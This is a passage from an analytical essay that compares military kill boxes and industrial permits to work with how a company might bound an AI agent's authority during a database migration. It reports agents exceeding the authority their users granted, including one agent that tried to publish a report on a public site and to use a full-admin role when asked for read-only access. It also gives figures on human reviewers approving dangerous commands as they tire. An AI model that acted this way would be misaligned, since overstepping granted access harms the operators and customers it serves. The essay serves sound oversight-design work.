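An officer can protect a clinic by drawing a circle around it, because the blast from a shell weakens with distance. Distance doesn't limit how a change in one computer system affects another. Adding one customer record might set off a welcome message, a credit check and a copy to a delivery firm in another country within a second, while leaving neighboring records in the database unaffected.

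Staff can check connections instead of distance. They list every program that reads from the new database or reacts to it, then cut each link or add it to the assumptions. The military ban on effects inside a no-fire area follows the same logic. But a large company may not have a complete list of its own connections, and Alder's staff were caught off guard even by a messaging service they knew about.

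Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. In Alder, the agent may write log entries. Suppose another program sends the logs to a contractor every night. If the agent copies a customer's address into the log to explain a problem, the contractor receives the address even though every step was permitted. To prevent this, the shop would need a rule about where customer data may go by any route, since a list of permitted effects is a poor substitute.

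Software has an advantage over artillery because people can undo many of its effects. But they have to prepare for this in advance, and few researchers seem to be working on the problem. In their survey of agents with lasting memories and credentials, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". Rollback also can't reverse a disclosure, such as giving an address to a stranger.

### An agent that misreads its limits or leaves them

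Pilots train for years and can face a court martial for ignoring an order, but an AI agent may misunderstand an order, lose it partway through a task or put finishing the task ahead of following it. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study in which researchers from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that, in 19.2 per cent of cases, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted.

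An agent does not have to understand its limits if another program enforces them. In this respect a company has more control over its agent than a commander has over a gun crew, who can fire into a closed kill box if nobody tells them it has closed. Enforcement by another program works for the routes that staff have thought of, but agents tend to look for others when the obvious one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both attempts.

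Alder's agent should therefore run on a machine that holds no other credentials and can reach only the two databases and the log folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such isolation safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The labour seems acceptable for a single night's work with a fixed list of effects.

Isolation does not prevent mistakes inside the permitted area. If the agent misreads the old layout and puts every customer's street name in the wrong field, it will make 1,200 permitted writes to the right database at the right time. Staff have to find that error when they read the sample.

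### A poor model of caution

Kill boxes are a strange starting point for anyone who wants to be careful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that permissive measures "facilitate attacks" and that restrictive ones "safeguard friendly forces", but neither phrase mentions civilians. A company that copied the procedure faithfully would work faster and protect its own systems, but its customers, like the villagers, would have no one representing them when decisions were made.

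This objection is fair, and it is why the privacy officer is on Alder's list and can suspend the zone. The permit to work is also a better model for the default, because dangerous work on a chemical plant is forbidden until someone issues a permit. HSE stresses that a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

HSE also tells managers to link permits for related jobs. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster found that the night shift on the North Sea oil platform had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve under a separate permit. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. If the shop opens a second zone for another agent on the same night, whoever approves it needs to see Alder's order too.

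Permits have also failed. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists wrong information on the permit, workers who do not follow its terms, and equipment that goes back into use in an unsafe condition. These failures closely resemble the outdated record, the ignored limit and the unconfirmed closing.

The military procedure is still useful because it covers situations that most permits do not. The members of a force that shares a kill box are often out of sight of one another, act within seconds and may have to change the boundaries while the box is in use. Software agents work more like this than like a welder, who stands beside the tank and can stop at the smell of gas. Alder therefore takes its default and its final declaration from the permit, and its rules for changes from the kill box.

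### Checks that nobody reads

More checks mean more requests for people to approve, and people soon stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. It also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check refused 89 per cent of dangerous commands.

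The testers were working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a shop's own engineers would, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check its default. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session.

Other evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer was sent only 64 per cent of the actions and the rest went unreviewed, 42 per cent of the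 dangerous ones got through. The result depends on Turan's assumption about how quickly people tire, which no one has yet measured for this kind of work.

Alder's design requires few human decisions. Over three hours, programs make about 2,400 checks at write time and reload the no-go list 30 times, while the head of customer data approves one order and the duty engineer answers six prompts. People seem to examine a plan more closely than a single command, since Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety.

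However, there is evidence against writing the limits in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants had written beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Several teams help write Alder's order, and each assumption in it has an owner, but nobody has shown that this makes advance limits work as well as the other two methods. A cautious organization would also run an automated reviewer.

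Approving orders can itself become routine. If twenty teams want zones for the same night, the head of customer data will face twenty forms at the end of the day. HSE warns of the same overload at the start of a shift and suggests spreading out the permits or adding people who can authorize them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice. The shop could occasionally submit an order with no list of no-go areas, and if the head of customer data signs it, the approvals have stopped working as a check.

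### Judgment inside the zone

A declared zone can make people less careful about what happens inside it, as happened with Tiger Force in Vietnam and before the bombing at Qana. In a company the effect would be milder. An engineer who sees strange traffic at 0200 may assume it's only the migration and go back to sleep.

The agent could make a similar mistake. If its instructions describe the database as cleared for changes, it may give less weight to signs that something is wrong, such as a customer record that changes while the agent is reading it. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended.

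The order for Alder should therefore state the purpose of the work and tell the agent to stop when a permitted action would not serve that purpose. The shop should leave its alarms on while the zone is in effect and send them to someone outside the migration team. An experiment could test whether telling agents that an area is clear affects how often they stop. Researchers would give agents the same task with and without that statement, plant evidence that the area isn't clear, and count how many agents stop.
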